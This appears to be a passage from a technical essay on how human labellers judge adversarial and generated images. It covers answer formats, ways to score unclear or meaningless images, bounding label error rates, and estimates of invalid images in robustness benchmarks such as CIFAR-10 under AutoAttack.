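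Beyer and colleagues also offered "illegible image" and "depiction of A as B" as answers, but dropped them from the results because raters did not use them. Labellers may still need such options for newly generated images. People had already voted to confirm that ImageNet's photographs contained the named object, which would have removed most illegible ones, but newly generated images have not been filtered this way.

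### Is a picture of a bird a bird?

Labellers may also agree completely about what is in an image and still disagree about whether a label applies to it. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) studied this with images from a public challenge. Ten participants searched a large photograph collection for images that they thought an automatic labeller had got wrong, and submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs, using 23 labels such as "bird", "lipstick" and "physician". Because they were looking for likely errors, the rates below are much higher than one would expect for ordinary photographs.

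In the first task, raters in the United States, India and Canada judged whether a label applied to an image. For the label "Bird", the options were "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell". Each image-label pair got 19 ratings, and "Unable to tell" was the most common answer for 2,039 pairs. Some of these images lacked the necessary context. For example, a photograph may not show whether a meal is a Thanksgiving dinner or whether people in white coats are physicians.

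In the second task, a different group of raters saw 8,326 of the pairs along with a machine's answer, and judged whether the machine was right. Parrish and colleagues called a verdict clear if at least 66% of raters agreed on yes or no, and ambiguous otherwise. By this standard, the verdict changed for 35.8% of the pairs:

| Change between the two tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Clear yes to clear no, or the reverse | 15 |
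| Ambiguous to clear | 1,886 |
| Clear to ambiguous | 1,078 |

The rewording almost never turned a yes into a no, but it often determined whether raters found an image ambiguous. For one image with the label "bird", 63% of raters in the first task couldn't tell whether it showed a bird. In the second task, 93% said it did, although the machine's answer was no.

The wording may not be the only cause of this. The two groups had different members, and the second group also received guidelines that defined the possible reasons for a machine's error. One of those reasons was "artistic depiction of the label". A rater who read that might reasonably infer that a drawn bird counts as a bird.

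When Parrish and colleagues combined both tasks, 38.5% of all pairs were ambiguous. Of the 2,781 pairs for "bird", 1,433 were ambiguous and only 43 got a clear no. Answers also varied with the raters' location. On one image, 92% of American raters accepted "bird", while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. Parrish and colleagues conclude that no single gold standard exists, and they recommend that people from the communities a model will affect do the labelling.

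That seems right for a label like "physician". For drawn birds, a simpler remedy is to decide beforehand whether they count and tell the labellers. Tsipras and colleagues, for instance, told theirs to select only photographs, "no drawings or paintings". Under that rule, the answer for a painted robin is clearly "no".

The rule against paintings would cause problems with generated images, however, because a generated dog can look painted and still be obviously a dog. Labellers who followed the rule would reject the image, and the researcher would conclude that it was no longer recognisable as a dog. Researchers testing whether a class is recognisable therefore have to tell labellers to ignore the style.

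### A button for "nothing meaningful"

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, gave their judges an "unclear" option and another for images that show nothing meaningful. They needed these options because their attack can change an image greatly.

The attack works inside BigGAN. The generator builds an image in a series of layers, each of which passes a large set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Early layers determine coarse features such as the shape of a building, and late ones determine fine detail such as the texture of a brick. The attack adds a small change $p_i$ to the output of each layer $g_i$:

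$$g_i'(a) = g_i(a) + p_i \odot \sigma_i$$

Here $a$ is the output of the previous layer and $\sigma_i$ is how much each activation normally varies. $\odot$ multiplies each number in $p_i$ by the corresponding number in $\sigma_i$, so that $p_i$ doesn't swamp activations that normally vary little.

The attacker picks a wrong class at random and adjusts the changes until the classifier predicts it. The combined size of the changes may not exceed a limit, which starts at 1 and rises a little after every step. This keeps the final change fairly small, though still visible. In one example, a classifier labelled a volcano "goldfish" after the attack darkened the sky, added erupting lava and put a rocky outcrop in the foreground.

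Dunn and colleagues attacked two standard classifiers and two trained to resist pixel changes. For each classifier, they ran the attack on all 18 layers, then separately on the first six, the middle six and the last six, for a total of 16 conditions.

The labelling had two stages:

1. Five judges looked at the unaltered image and the name of the requested class. They could answer that the image showed this class, that it showed something else, that it was unclear, or that it was "not an image of anything meaningful". A button opened a web image search for anyone who did not know the class.
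2. If a majority saw the requested class, the judges who had voted for it looked at the altered image, with the original beside it, and chose from the same four answers. The attack succeeded if a majority of them still saw the class.

Only three to five people voted in the second stage, and when three voted, two votes were enough. These judges had already been willing to accept the generator's version of the class. They may have recognised a distorted volcano because the original was next to it, while somebody who saw it alone would have been puzzled.

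On average, judges saw 192 images per condition that no attack had altered, and they rejected the intended label for 53 of them (28%). The classifier had given all 53 the intended label, because Dunn and colleagues had already skipped every image that it labelled differently.

Without the first stage, a researcher would have counted those 53 answers as correct before the attack and counted the same images as errors after it. Both counts would have been baseless, and together they would have made the attack look more damaging than it was.

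The number of rejections also depended on the judges. For one of the pixel-resistant classifiers, they rejected 69 of 164 images in the condition that altered the first six layers and 43 of 166 in the one that altered the middle six. But the first stage used only unaltered images, which Dunn and colleagues drew from the same list of classes and random inputs in every condition. The two sets should have been nearly identical, so the most likely explanation is that the judges were stricter in one condition than in the other.

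If an altered image failed the second vote, Dunn and colleagues recorded that the attack had found no suitable change and kept the image in the total as a success for the classifier. They do not publish how often the judges chose each answer, and they say only that the vote was on whether the image showed the class. "Something else", "unclear" and "not meaningful" apparently all had the same effect.

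This discards useful information, since the classifier's answer on an image labelled "something else" could be correct or a true error. Labellers' choices among the four buttons would not have fully determined which, because nobody asked them what the image showed instead.

Even by this cautious count, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of the starting images for each of the four classifiers when it could change every layer. The most surprising result was that training against small pixel changes had apparently made classifiers easier to fool with coarse ones. When the attack could change only the first six layers, which control coarse features, the changes that fooled the two pixel-resistant classifiers had average sizes of 33 and 29, compared with 97 and 89 for the standard ones.

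### Replacing the judges with a limit

Dunn and colleagues also consider replacing judges with a fixed limit on the size of the changes, as in a pixel-bounded attack. With a higher limit, researchers find more errors, but more of them are false. They write that the only ways to avoid label errors completely are to have people label the images or to use changes that cannot affect the class, which they call "very limiting".

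Dunn and colleagues chose the limit in their 2021 study of faults in ImageNet classifiers. They define a suitable limit as one within which the label never changes, but in the 2020 experiments they cite in support, only about 80% of labels stayed the same.

Limiting the changes also doesn't fix bad starting images. The 2021 study assumes that BigGAN's images show the requested class, and cites the 2020 experiments as verifying that they consistently do. That is hard to reconcile with a rejection rate of 28%. If both rates carried over, only about 58% of the test images (0.72 × 0.80) would show the requested class both before and after the attack.

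The study gives a good reason for accepting unrealistic images. If a classifier recognises an artificial-looking palace but calls it a castle when clouds appear in the sky, it is relying on the wrong feature. But people must still be able to recognise the palace, and a limit can't guarantee that.

### Admitting only unambiguous images

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in 2018 that would instead throw out every image that anybody doubted. Defenders would submit classifiers that distinguish birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any image they liked. To win, an attacker would need an image that was unambiguously one of the two and that the classifier confidently labelled as the other.

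At least three paid labellers would check each image. They would answer separately whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, and toys, paintings and other depictions counted as a yes. For each question they could answer "definitely yes" or "definitely no", or say they were unsure and give their best guess. A labeller was supposed to choose "definitely" only if confident that no other labeller would guess the opposite. This rule should catch some images that one labeller happens to recognise but most people wouldn't.

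The taskers then outlined the largest bird or bicycle and confirmed that it was complete, uncovered and real. Photorealistic renderings were acceptable, but paintings, toys and sculptures were not. The image qualified only if it passed these checks, the object took up at least half of the picture, and all the taskers said "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other. A photograph of a bicycle with a bird sticker on its frame would fail because it contains a depiction of a bird.

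Requiring unanimity is much stricter than requiring a majority. Suppose each labeller independently has an 80% chance of accepting an image. A majority of five will accept it 94% of the time, but three labellers will all accept it only 51% of the time.

Classifiers could also decline to label an image, by answering "abstain" instead of "bird" or "bicycle". They could do this on any image from an attacker without penalty. To stop defenders from submitting a classifier that always abstained, the rules limited abstentions to 20% of a private set of ordinary images and required correct labels on the rest.

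Under these rules, nobody has to decide the correct answer for a meaningless image, because the taskers reject it and it has no effect on the contest. A classifier is neither penalized for confidently calling random static a bird nor rewarded for abstaining.

A defender who thought an accepted image was ambiguous could appeal to a review board of organisers, which would either consult more taskers or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal against a rejection only in exceptional cases, because Brown and colleagues expected submitting a similar image would usually be easier. A wrongly rejected image could still let a broken classifier win, so the board would review all rejected images before awarding the main prize, which required 90 days without a successful attack. The organisers also planned to publish every tasker's answers.

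These strict rules make a successful attack very hard to dispute, but they also narrow what a surviving defence would prove. For example, a photo of a bird half hidden by a branch would not qualify as a test, but a self-driving car has to notice people half hidden by parked vans. The rules also need two classes that people rarely confuse, so they would be hard to apply to ImageNet's dog breeds.

### Rating every class

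A last format asks about every class separately and lets all the answers be zero. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, used it to find out which of several classifiers best predicts what people see. They did this with images on which two classifiers disagree. Starting from random noise, they changed the pixels of an image $x$ to maximise

$$\min\{\,p_A(y_a \mid x),\ 1 - p_A(y_b \mid x),\ p_B(y_b \mid x),\ 1 - p_B(y_a \mid x)\,\}$$

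where $p_A(y_a \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier $A$ gives to class $y_a$ being in the image. If $y_a$ is a three and $y_b$ a seven, the score is high only when $A$ detects a three and no seven while $B$ detects a seven and no three.

Golan and colleagues point out that testing two classifiers on images where they contradict each other avoids having to assume an intended label. At least one of the classifiers must be wrong, whatever people see.

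Thirty people looked at 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For each image, they rated the presence of every digit on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so a person could give high ratings to two digits or zero to all ten. Golan and colleagues adapted the classifiers to give each digit a separate probability, so that a classifier could also assign a low probability to all ten.

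Most of the classifiers had learned only to map images to labels. Images generated to make two of these classifiers disagree were usually meaningless to people, whose ratings therefore contradicted both. Forcing people to choose between the two classifiers' labels, such as three and seven, would have hidden this, because every answer would have agreed with one of the classifiers. One classifier had been trained on non-digit images as well, but it still detected digits where people saw none.

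A classifier that learns what images of each digit look like produced the probabilities that correlated best with the ratings. Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 people and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a classifier with a partly similar design did best. In both experiments, the average ratings of the other participants predicted a person's ratings better than any classifier did.

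Zeros for every class are still ambiguous, because a clear letter A and a patch of static would both get them. The format is also laborious, since each person has to give ten ratings for each of 820 images, or 8,200 in total. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that many ratings would cover about eight images.

Researchers can shorten the labelling by asking about only a few likely classes, as Tsipras and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues did for photographs. Both groups drew up their shortlists mainly from several classifiers' predictions. This is riskier with adversarial images, because an attack that fools one classifier often fools others, so the shortlist might leave out the class that people see.

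## How unclear and meaningless answers change the error rate

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 2,000 adversarial images, and it gives the intended label for 1,000 of them. By the usual count, its robust accuracy is 50%. The researcher then shows the other 1,000 images to labellers, who may say that they can't name a class. They give the intended label to 620 images and another label to 130, and they judge 150 unclear and 100 meaningless.

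Let $F$ be the number of images that fool the classifier, and let $a$, $b$, $u$ and $m$ be the four counts in that order, so that $F = a + b + u + m$. The unclear and meaningless images together are the undecided ones. There are at least four ways to work out how many of the classifier's apparent errors are real:

| Scoring rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the intended label | $F/F$ | 100% |
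| Drop the undecided images | $a/(a+b)$ | 82.7% |
| Count only confirmed errors | $a/F$ | 62% |
| Give a range | $a/F$ to $(a+u)/F$ | 62–77% |

Treating 100% as the highest achievable accuracy assumes, without testing people, that every attacked image still fits its original label. When an attack changes some images so much that their labels no longer fit, this assumption makes classifiers look worse than they are. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels.

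Dropping the 250 undecided images gives the same result as assuming that 82.7% of them (about 207) show the intended label. That is hard to believe of the 100 images in which labellers saw no object. If the researcher drops only the unclear images and keeps the meaningless ones in the total, the score falls to 620/850, or 72.9%.

Counting only confirmed errors goes to the other extreme by treating every unclear image as having lost its label. The range covers both possibilities. At its upper end, all 150 unclear images show the intended label, but the meaningless ones still do not. The range is $u/F$ wide, here 15 percentage points. Testing more images of the same kind would not narrow it, because about 15% of them would be unclear too.

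Doctors have a similar problem with unreadable scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* compares a heart scan with a more invasive test, and 78 of the 285 blood vessels were unreadable on the scan. The scan's accuracy was 87% without those vessels and 66% with them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting unreadable results in a separate row. For a single accuracy figure, it recommends the "intention to diagnose" rule, which counts every unreadable result as an error.

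That rule would be unfair to an image classifier, because an unclear image is a failure of the reference (the human labellers), whereas an unreadable scan is a failure of the test being studied. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* puts the reference's failure rate at 0.1% across 26 heart studies. In the example here, the reference fails for a quarter of the images.

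### Checking the images that show another class

The 130 images in $b$ need one more check, because the answer "teddy bear" is right if people see a teddy bear and a true error if they see a chow.

The researcher therefore has to compare the classifier's answer with the perceived class. If the two match for 90 of the 130 images and differ for the other 40, there are 620 + 40 = 660 true errors, or 66% of $F$. Without this check, the researcher knows only that between 620 and 750 of the decided images are true errors.

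$a/F$ therefore measures how often the attack kept the intended label while fooling the classifier, whereas the share of true errors measures how often the classifier was wrong about something people could recognise. The check needs no further labelling if labellers named the class they saw instead of pressing a button for "something else".

### What forced choice does to the counts

In a forced choice, all 250 undecided images end up in $a$ or $b$. How many go to each depends on the list of classes and on how people guess. The table assumes one labeller per image:

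| How labellers deal with the undecided images | Recorded $a$ | Recorded $b$ | $a/F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly among ten classes | 645 | 355 | 64.5% |
| Guess evenly between two classes | 745 | 255 | 74.5% |
| Choose the intended label for every unclear image, and guess among ten classes for the rest | 780 | 220 | 78% |

The images are the same in every row. A reader given only one of these scores could not tell that a quarter of the images had no agreed class, or work out the range, because nobody recorded $u$.

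Agreement between labellers doesn't solve this. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which studies the same problem in texts that political scientists sort into categories, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out that a rule for unclear cases, such as coding them all as zero, may raise agreement while making the labels less valid. Similarly, if image labellers were told to answer "no" when in doubt, they would agree on every smear, but their answers would look the same as confident judgements that an image doesn't show a dog.

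Nakamura and colleagues propose a range much like the one above, setting every ambiguous text to zero for the lower end and to one for the upper end. They recommend treating a text as ambiguous whenever another reading is defensible, because marking a clear text as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, while missing an ambiguous one can make it too narrow.

In the worked example, suppose 50 of the 620 "intended label" verdicts came from narrow majorities that a second group of labellers might overturn. If the researcher moves them to the unclear group, the range becomes 57–77%. The upper end stays the same, but there are fewer confirmed errors.

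### Removing bad images from one side only

A researcher who learns that 380 of the 1,000 fooling images are invalid may want to delete them. That would leave 620 errors and 1,000 correct answers, raising robust accuracy from 50% to 61.7% (1,000/1,620).

But the labellers never looked at the 1,000 images that the classifier got "right", and some of those will be bad too. If 38% of them are, deleting the bad images from both groups leaves 620 errors and 620 correct answers, so robust accuracy is 50% again, and the whole improvement came from removing bad images only from the errors.

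In general, let $S$ be the number of images on which the classifier gave the intended label, and let $r_S$ and $r_F$ be the shares of bad images among its successes and failures. After removing both, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{S(1-r_S)}{S(1-r_S) + F(1-r_F)}$$

This equals the original figure only if $r_S = r_F$, and either rate could be larger. A malformed image of a dog is more likely than a good one to confuse the classifier, which would make $r_F$ larger. But many attacks stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so an image that never fools the classifier goes through every step and may end up more distorted than one that fooled it early. That would make $r_S$ larger.

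The share among successes, $r_S$, can be large. It was 28% among the BigGAN images that Dunn and colleagues showed their judges, but those images had not been attacked, so the figure is only a rough guide. With $r_S$ = 28% in the worked example, robust accuracy would be 720/1,340, or 53.7%, and most of the rise to 61.7% would disappear. To estimate $r_S$, a researcher can have people label a random sample of the successes, mixed with failures so that the labellers don't know which is which.

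Dunn and colleagues count every altered image that failed the judges' vote as a success for the classifier. In the worked example, this rule would give 1,380 successes out of 2,000, or 69%. The rule is reasonable for measuring how often the attack demonstrably works, but 380 of those successes are images where the classifier did not give the intended label. In up to 130 of those 380, it may have made a true error.

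Deleting images can also distort a comparison unintentionally. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, rescored a model on images from ImageNet-Hard, a test set of images that an earlier model had failed to classify correctly. Guo counted an answer as correct only if human annotators had found that class in the picture, and so left out 697 images with no ImageNet class. An early version of the analysis compared the new score on the remaining 4,767 images with the old score on all 5,464 and found a gain of 2.7 points. About 1.7 of those points came from dropping the 697 images, on which the model had scored 50.8% under the old labels. When both scores were calculated on the 4,767 images, the new scoring raised the result from 64.3% to 65.3%.

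### How two classifiers can swap ranks

The scoring rule matters most when one classifier's failures include more undecided images than another's. Let classifier A be the one from the worked example, and suppose that classifier B faces its own 2,000 adversarial images:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fool it | 1,000 | 900 |
| Intended label | 620 | 700 |
| Another class | 130 | 80 |
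| Unclear | 150 | 80 |
| Meaningless | 100 | 40 |
| Error rate by intended label | 50% | 45% |
| Confirmed errors, of all 2,000 images | 31% | 35% |
| Range if unclear images may count | 31–38.5% | 35–39% |

B looks more robust if the researcher trusts the intended labels, but A does if only confirmed errors count. Because their error ranges overlap, the labels do not show which is more robust. The labels would show this if the top of A's range were below the bottom of B's.

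The ranking of two networks reverses when the one with more apparent errors has a sufficiently smaller share of valid ones. In the digit experiments with a retrained generator, 80% of the images that fooled the more robust network kept their intended label, against 90% for the undefended one. At those rates, an attack could fool the robust network 12.5% more often and still produce the same number of confirmed errors on each (1.125 × 0.80 = 0.90). The ranking of two networks whose apparent errors differ by less than that could easily switch once only confirmed errors are counted.

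Labellers can also create a spurious difference between classifiers. Dunn and colleagues' judges were apparently stricter in some conditions than in others. If different labellers judge each classifier's images, or the same labellers judge them on different days, differences in strictness can affect the comparison. It is safer to shuffle all the images together and give them to the same people.

### One annotator's unclear images

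Guo published enough detail to calculate a range for two real test sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. Both used a failure screen, a rule that keeps an image only if chosen models get it wrong. ImageNet-A contains web photographs that people checked after the screen. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, and most of the rest is sketches and ObjectNet's photographs of everyday objects.

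Guo wanted to know how many official labels were wrong. One volunteer looked at 200 images from ImageNet-A and 200 from ImageNet-Hard's other sources (those outside ImageNet). For each image, the volunteer saw the accepted class names with dictionary definitions, but no model's answer, and answered "correct", "wrong" or "unclear".

If $w$ of $n$ labels are wrong and $u$ are unclear, the share of wrong labels lies between $w/n$ and $(w+u)/n$. The two sets of answers give:

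| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard's other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 140 | 143 |
| Called wrong | 14 | 58 |
| Unclear | 60 | 57 |
| Wrong, as a share of decided images | 10% | 41% |
| Lower end | 14/200 = 7% | 58/200 = 29% |
| Upper end | 74/200 = 37% | 115/200 = 57.5% |

Guo also gives 95% confidence intervals for the shares among decided images: 5–16% for ImageNet-A and 33–48% for the other sources. These intervals reflect the chance that another 200 images would have given a different result, and they would shrink with a larger sample. The range of 7–37%, by contrast, would stay about as wide even if the volunteer labelled all 7,500 images in ImageNet-A.

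Guo concludes that ImageNet-A shows no measurable build-up of wrong labels, because its 10% share of wrong labels is no higher than the 11.1% in ImageNet's own validation set. The decided images support that conclusion, but they don't rule out a build-up. If most of the unclear images are mislabelled, the true share could be three times ImageNet's.

The range hardly matters when few images are unclear. When Guo replayed one strict failure screen on ImageNet's validation set, only 59 of 1,892 images were marked unsure, and the error rate ranged from 60% to 63%.

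### When it is safe to drop unclear images

The same arithmetic applies to any missing answer, and economists have studied it for decades. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains it by splitting a population into the cases whose outcome somebody observed and the rest. For ImageNet-A, 70% of the images have a decided label, and 10% of those labels are wrong. If $x$ is the unknown share of wrong labels among the other 30%, the total is

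$$0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.30 \times x$$

The answers contain no information about $x$, the error rate on the unclear images, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The total error rate is 7% if $x$ is 0 and 37% if $x$ is 1. Dropping the unclear images gives 10%, which equals the total error rate only if $x$ is also 10%.

Statisticians call that assumption "missing at random", meaning that whether an answer is missing has nothing to do with what the answer would have been. It would be reasonable if a labeller's browser had crashed on 60 random images. Manski argues that it is rarely credible when researchers only observe which answers are missing. It seems especially doubtful for adversarial images, because an attack that removes a dog's distinguishing features makes the image both less likely to show the intended label and harder to decide on.

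Even when such ranges are wide, they show how much of a precise estimate comes from its assumptions. The usual objection is that they are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down for roughly this reason. Manski replies that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

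Collecting better answers can narrow the range. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), ranges that rest on no assumptions improve only with better data, such as data with fewer missing answers. If experts could decide 40 of the 60 unclear ImageNet-A images, the range would narrow from 30 points to 10. Experts cannot help with a generated image that shows no definite breed, so for such images the range shows how much the score depends on which convention is chosen.

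Researchers can also make a weaker assumption than "missing at random". Manski and Molinari (2020) did this in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, early in the pandemic, when only about 1.2% of Italy's population had been tested. With no assumption about untested people, the infection rate could have been almost anything. Because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, Manski and Molinari assumed only that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. This narrowed the range for Italy to 0.3–51%.

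A similar assumption for Guo's images is that the unclear ones are at least as likely to be mislabelled as the decided ones. This narrows the ranges to 10–37% for ImageNet-A and 41–57.5% for ImageNet-Hard's other sources by raising their lower ends. The ranges no longer overlap, so under this assumption the other sources have more wrong labels than ImageNet-A. Without it, ImageNet-A could have more, but only if its 60 unclear images included at least 45 more wrong labels than the other sources' 57 unclear images.

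The assumption is plausible because a wrong label should often make an annotator hesitate. It could be wrong if the annotator hesitated mainly over images of look-alike species whose original labels were correct.

In the worked example, the corresponding assumption is that unclear images are no more likely than decided ones to show the intended label. At most 82.7% of the 150 unclear images, or 124, would then show it, and the upper end of the range would fall from 77% to 74.4%.

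### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

The analysis so far has treated every decided answer as true. Guo tested this assumption by adding 30 control images from ImageNet. Two earlier relabellings had agreed that 15 of their labels were correct and 15 were wrong. The volunteer decided on all 15 correct labels and 14 of the wrong ones. They called none of the correct labels wrong, but they called 4 of the 14 wrong labels correct.

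Let $p$ be the true share of wrong labels, $f_w$ the share of correct labels that the annotator calls wrong, and $f_c$ the share of wrong labels that the annotator calls correct. The share the annotator reports is then

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1 - f_c) + (1 - p)f_w$$

The first term is the wrong labels that the annotator catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f_w}{1 - f_w - f_c}$$

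With $f_w = 0$ and $f_c = 4/14 \approx 0.29$, the formula divides each reported share by about 0.71. The 10% for ImageNet-A becomes 14%, and the 41% for ImageNet-Hard's other sources becomes 57%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

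The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of $f_w$ and $f_c$, and Guo estimates $f_c$ from only 14 images. The annotator missed four of them, which gives a corrected share of 57% for the other sources. With two misses the share would be 47%, and with six it would be 71%. Guo's interval for the 57% is therefore wide, from 40% to 90%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when the denominator is small, a slight error in it changes the result a great deal. When Guo applied the same kind of correction to two AI judges on ImageNet-A, the denominator was 0.06, and the estimate was 43% with an interval of 16–70%.

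The formula also assumes that the labeller makes mistakes at the same rate on the control images as on the rest, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own use of the method. Guo's controls were ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the decided images from the other sources were sketches. For the 32 decided images from ObjectNet, the correction raises the share of wrong labels from 66% to 92%. If the annotator had called 75% of those labels wrong, the corrected share would have been 105%, which is impossible. Guo also notes that ObjectNet's labels come from how its photographs were taken, so "wrong" may partly mean that the annotator could not recognise the object.

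Correcting the decided answers does not resolve the unclear ones. Manski and Molinari had to allow for both problems, since most people were untested and some negative test results were false. Applied to Guo's figures, the same approach gives about 81 wrong labels among the 143 decided images from the other sources, instead of 58. The error rate is then 41% if all 57 unclear images are counted as correct and 69% if they are all counted as wrong. For ImageNet-A, the range is 10–40%.

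## Small pixel changes that remove the original class

In a pixel-bounded attack, the researcher gives the altered image the same label as the original photograph. This seems safe when the limit on pixel changes is small. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attack change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. Random changes of that size look like faint grain, and people can still recognise the object.

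An attack searches for the most damaging change within the limit, rather than picking one at random. Whether that change also affects how people see the image depends on which features the attacked classifier relies on.

### Why robust classifiers are different

An attack on a standard classifier can exploit quirks that people don't notice. Adversarial training removes many of those quirks by training the classifier on attacked photographs instead of the originals:

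$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

The inner step finds the change $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss $L$. The outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the classifier still outputs the original label $y$. Patterns that a small change can produce become useless, so the classifier has to rely on features that are harder to produce. Many of these are presumably features that people also use, such as the shape of a muzzle. To make such a classifier output "dog", an attacker may have to draw something that looks like a dog.

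Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal. They attacked four versions of one network, a standard one and three with adversarial training. Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, they limited its total size:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. People saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the nine animals. Changes that fooled the standard network hardly affected their answers. But when the changes came from one of the robust networks and had a total size of 30, about 90% of the answers named a different animal from the original. When the changes were targeted at a particular animal, people picked that animal about 60% of the time,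 compared with 11% by chance.

The nine-way choice probably inflates the 60% somewhat. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random static instead of photographs, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time. For some animals, though, the images were often unconvincing, so people may have been picking whichever option fit best.

A size of 30 is also large by the standards of robustness tests. The usual ImageNet limit is 4/255 per colour value. If an attack used all of it on every one of the 150,528 values in a photograph, the total size would be

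$$\frac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

so Gaziv and colleagues allowed about five times as much. They also found that people typically needed about twice as large a change as a second robust network did before it disrupted their answers equally. At smaller sizes, then, an attack can fool a robust network on many images that people still recognise.

Robust classifiers also share only some of people's category boundaries. Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN to make 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people chose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to have it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer among the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

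The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because whichever answer a person chose, exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with it. But the experiment did show that none of the four was clearly better than the rest. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time.

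We would therefore expect an attack on a robust classifier to produce some images in which people see the class the classifier predicts, and others in which they still see the original class.

### Counting invalid images on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues measured this mixture for a CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained, which was then the most robust. It labelled 93.68% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the limit of 8/255, it labelled about 7,371 of the 10,000 images correctly, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It got the other 2,629 wrong, including roughly 632 that it also got wrong without any attack.

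Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 images, choosing one of the ten classes for each and rating their confidence as low or high. The people worked at their own convenience over several days and also labelled the original photographs. On the attacked images, the people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time.

Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, since labellers were often right even when they lacked confidence. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called an image valid only if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

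The invalid images were of two kinds. For the "deceptive" images (about 284, or 39% of the total), most people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. The attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that were clearly absent from the original photographs. In one case, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse. The "ambiguous" images showed no object clearly.

Bartoldson and colleagues then calculated two scores, with and without the invalid images:

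| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated average person | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The second row is a calculation, because nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the classifier got right. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of these right too, and added the 1,675 or so that the average person got right among the remaining 2,629, for a total of about 9,046 out of 10,000. They take this as an estimate of the human ceiling, reasoning that a classifier can't reasonably be expected to reach 100% on the test if people can't.

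They reached a similar figure by a different route. After training many classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data, they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the classifier and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, so $E$ is the loss that scaling cannot remove. With perfect synthetic training images, $E$ was 0.48. In the paper's data, accuracy at loss $L$ was roughly $1.2575 - 0.7496L$, so the best achievable accuracy would be about 90%. Even matching human accuracy would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

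The match with the human figure may be partly luck. A second formula, fitted to more of the training runs, put $E$ at 0.52, which gives a ceiling of about 87% by the same conversion.

### How reliable is the count?

The often-repeated figure of 10% invalid images is the average labeller's error rate (100% − 90.46%), which includes mistakes on images that other labellers recognised. Under the validity rule, 727 of the 10,000 images (7.3%) are invalid.

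That rule is also fairly lenient. If an image looks half like a horse and half like a dog, and all four labellers pick one of the two at random, at least two of them will pick the original class 69% of the time, and the image will count as valid. It will also count as valid if one person is confident it is a horse and the other two are just as confident it is a dog. A study that used majority votes, or gave labellers an "unclear" button, would probably have found more than 727 images without an agreed original class.

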